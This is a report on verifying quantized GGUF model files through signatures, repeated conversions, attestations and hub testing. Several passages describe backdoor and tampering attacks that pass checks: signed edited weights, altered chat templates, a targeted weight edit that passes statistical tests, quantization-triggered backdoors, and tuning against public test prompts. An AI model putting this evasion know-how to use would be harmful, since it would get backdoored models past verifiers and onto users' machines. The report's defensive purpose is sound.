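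According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025 and marks them with a "Signed" badge. The AI company Cohere announced in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) that it had begun signing its Command models on Hugging Face. IBM signs its Granite models, though its *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls signing "an experimental feature" that may change.

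OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype signing system at Kaggle, Google's hub for data and models, that requires no extra work from the uploader. The hub signs each model during upload with the uploader's identity, verifies the signature and displays the result. Users who don't trust the hub can verify the signature themselves.

Adoption elsewhere is limited. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) listed integration with more hubs and software frameworks as future work. In July 2026, Maruseac was still asking for volunteers to add signing to tools like Ollama. The security menu in Hugging Face's documentation lists signatures for individual changes to a repository but has no entry for model signing.

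Publishers sign models, but verification during download "remains manual", according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers load models. Maruseac hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch will one day check a model's signature before loading it and stop if the check fails.

Most local users would gain little even then, because they run converted copies. Quantization changes every weight file, so the developer's signature no longer matches. Whoever converts the model can sign the new file, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored file just as easily. Fogel and colleagues write that, in practice, GGUF files circulate without signatures or any record of how they were built.

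### What it takes to repeat a conversion

A verifier can check that a converted file came from its original by running the conversion again and comparing hashes. Much ordinary software can already be checked this way. About 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical in the project's repeated test builds.

For a GGUF file, this requires every input named in the first section, including the full-precision weights, the recipe, the compiler used to build the quantization software and the processor that ran it.

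Liu and Tsai looked for these inputs in the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no weights, and none of the other 198 recorded every input. Weights and calibration data were available for up to 148, and 19 named the version of llama.cpp, the program that usually does the quantizing. None recorded the compiler, processor or arithmetic settings used to build llama.cpp, partly because GGUF has no standard field for them. These figures measure record-keeping, and a verifier who guesses the missing settings may still produce a matching file.

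The researchers tried this on four Qwen repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. The table shows how many of the 335 tables of weights in a 4-bit Qwen3.5-0.8B file they reproduced exactly.

| Build of the quantization software | Standard recipe | Publisher's actual recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Arm processor, default settings | 140 | 193 |
| Arm processor, contraction off | 260 | 335 |
| x86 processor, default settings | 260 | 335 |

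The recipe was a problem because the label "Q4_K_M" did not fully describe the file: the publisher had kept some tables at higher precision than the standard recipe does. The model's page does not mention this, but a verifier can copy the precision of every table from the file's header. Conversions with the actual recipes exactly reproduced the files for all 23 quantized formats in the repository, while the standard recipes reproduced none.

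*Contraction* means multiplying two numbers and adding a third in one operation, rounding only once, at the end, instead of after each step. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.01 if the computer first rounds the product to 5.61, and to 0.0088 if it doesn't. Such a difference can change the result of the search for a block's best scale, and therefore the stored weights.

With the right recipe and contraction off, seven of the eight files from the four repositories matched on the x86 processor. The eighth came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapts to the processor it is built on, and none of six builds reproduced it. On the Arm processor, two of the seven also failed to match, because one table in each contained blocks of zeros that the two processors store as different codes. The codes stand for the same numbers, so the mismatch is harmless.

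The publisher had linked the calibration text it used, but when Liu and Tsai recomputed the statistics that the quantizer takes from that text, none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. The values were off by a median of about 0.005%, yet using them changed 141 of the 335 tables in the quantized file. A publisher therefore has to supply the statistics, not just the text.

The earlier step from a developer's release to a full-precision GGUF file can be repeated too. In the one repository where the researchers tried it, the file matched exactly.

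Much of this is easy to fix. In a separate test, turning contraction off made the output in each of four formats identical on both processors. One model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference small enough to be chance. A proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026. Publishers would also have to record the version and recipe and share their calibration statistics.

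### When the files almost match

A verifier who can't get an exact match might check whether an honest build could have produced the differences. Liu and Tsai tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Honest builds on different machines changed a few weights slightly, while random tampering with the stored codes usually changed each affected weight by much more. Their statistical tests detected tampering only above a certain amount. If the verifier did not know which machine had made the file, about two million altered weights could pass as honest variation.

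A targeted change needed to alter far fewer weights. By slightly editing the weights that represent one word, the researchers made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the file still passed all their statistical tests. The same kind of edit failed on one of three prompts, but the result shows that a near match does not prove that nobody tampered with the file.

Checking a random sample of the file is also unattractive. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million superblocks. If an attacker altered 100 of them, a verifier would have to recompute about 810,000 to have a 95% chance of including an altered one. The verifier may need to download the full-precision weights anyway, and could then repeat the whole conversion.

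Defenses such as EFRAP and QuantGuard make it harder to verify a file by repeating its conversion, because their output will not match a standard conversion. Anyone verifying a repaired file has to repeat the repair as well.

### Records that vouch for a conversion

Few users will quantize a model again to check a download. Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a list of all the inputs, and that independent parties repeat the conversion and record the results in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry without being noticed. Users would only need to look up the result.

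The open-source project ggufpacker already does part of this. It packages the inputs of a conversion and publishes records showing that different machines produced the same file. For files made before the project's fix for contraction, it can reproduce 8-bit versions exactly but cannot verify most k-quants.

When a conversion can't be repeated exactly, a *trusted execution environment* might help. This protected part of a processor can sign a statement about which program ran on which inputs. Liu and Tsai suggest it as a fallback for methods such as GPTQ and AWQ that run on graphics processors. The user has to trust the hardware, and the statement shows only that an approved program ran on the listed inputs. Cryptographers have also developed ways to prove that a model computed a particular answer, but these apply to running a model, not converting it.

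Standards are moving toward such records. The next major version of OpenSSF's format should be able to carry a signed claim that one model is a quantization of another, along with evaluation results. In OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), the Coalition, an industry group, sets out stages in which companies move from signatures to chains of signatures that trace a model's history, and then to structured claims that software can check against company policy. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (2026), which Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual, proposes recording hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the quantization tool. But Liu and Tsai found that none of the specifications they examined requires a link between the quantized file and its calibration data,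 or enough detail about the software build to recreate it.

### When every signature and hash is correct

The table compares the three kinds of assurance, assuming the user checks for the expected signer, the verifier has the inputs, and an honest conversion has only one possible output.

| What happened | Signature on the deployed file | Repeated conversion | Tests of the deployed file |
|---|---|---|---|
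| Someone swapped the file on a mirror | Fails | Differs | May reveal it |
| The converter edited the weights and signed the result | Valid | Differs | May reveal it |
| The converter altered the chat template and signed the result | Valid | Differs if the verifier uses the developer's template | May reveal it |
| The converter chose harmful calibration data | Valid | Matches | May reveal it |
| An honest conversion broke the model | Valid | Matches | Usually reveal it |
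| The author crafted a model that honest quantization makes harmful | Valid | Matches | May reveal it |

In the last case, every signature and hash is correct, because the author published the original and nobody altered anything on the way. The same applies to the models that Chen and colleagues built for honest compilers.

This follows from how the checks work, but Liu and Tsai do not demonstrate it with a working attack. They ran the published code for the GGUF attack on a small model, but it did not produce a backdoor. The broken Ollama files that Patodiya rebuilt exactly are direct evidence for the row above this one in the table.

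A signature still has some value against a crafted model because it identifies the publisher. Once someone discovers the attack, a company with good records can find every system that uses the model or a conversion of it.

### What testing costs

Testing the deployed file is the only check in the table that examines behavior, and it has to cover every version that people use. One model in nine GGUF formats on two inference engines makes 18 combinations. A paired audit with 1,000 prompts per combination needs 18,000 runs, plus the runs on the full-precision reference. The repository with 23 formats would need 46,000 on the same two engines, plus the reference runs. Each update to the model, its template or the engine requires another round of tests.

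Searching for broken files takes much less testing. Patodiya first gave each of the 305 files from Ollama's library 15 short programming tasks, then ran all 164 tasks of a standard benchmark on the files that seemed broken. The first round took 4,575 attempts, while running the full benchmark on every file would have taken 50,020. Patodiya also retested 66 of the files that had passed and found none broken, although a sample that size could miss a failure rate of a few percent.

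The seven broken files were all heavily compressed versions of models with at most four billion weights. Adding calibration data, with everything else unchanged, raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from zero solved tasks to between 76 and 113, depending on the format. But the 1.5-billion-weight version worked without calibration data, so a publisher cannot tell from the recipe alone which files will fail.

A short test like this would probably miss an attack, because the attacked StarCoder-3b, once compressed, did about as well as the original on ordinary programming problems.

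### What hubs check now

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a scanner examines every file in a repository each time someone changes it, but the 2 GB limit that Cornelißen reports would exclude most weight files. Outside scanners also check for files that can run code, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls Hugging Face the only major hub with built-in scanners.

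None of these scans involves asking the model a question, and the registries in Patodiya's study documented no functional tests either.

Dardini and colleagues argue that anyone who certifies a model's behavior must cover the final deployed configuration. They focus on military devices, which may need small models because they cannot rely on a network connection. But the researchers do not claim that military reviewers skip this step, and their experiments show only what could happen if reviewers did.

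### Should hubs run the tests?

Hubs are in a good position to test converted models. One test of a popular file serves everyone who downloads it, and a hub can use the file's hash to recognize exact copies without testing them again. A hub often also has the full-precision version that serves as the reference. At least 111 of the 198 repositories that Liu and Tsai examined contained one alongside the compressed versions. A user with a small laptop may be unable to run the full-precision version.

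The main objection to testing every file is the amount of computation required. Hugging Face had about 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, so even 15 prompts for each would mean 27 million runs. Testing only the most popular files would require fewer runs but would probably have missed the five malicious repositories in November, since none was widely downloaded.

LM Studio's reply to Pillar Security left responsibility to users, while Fogel and colleagues argue that distributors and platform operators share the duty to check templates. If a hub accepted this duty for model behavior, users might read a "tested" label as a promise of safety. But an attacker could run a public set of test prompts before uploading and adjust the model until it passed. Keeping the prompts secret would make that harder, though outsiders could not then judge how good the tests were.

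These objections are much weaker against tests for broken files, because such tests are short, the failures are obvious, and Ollama already chooses which files go into its official library. Tests for hidden behavior depend more on how someone will use the model. Unlike a hub, a company knows which tools it will connect to an agent and which mistakes would be dangerous there.
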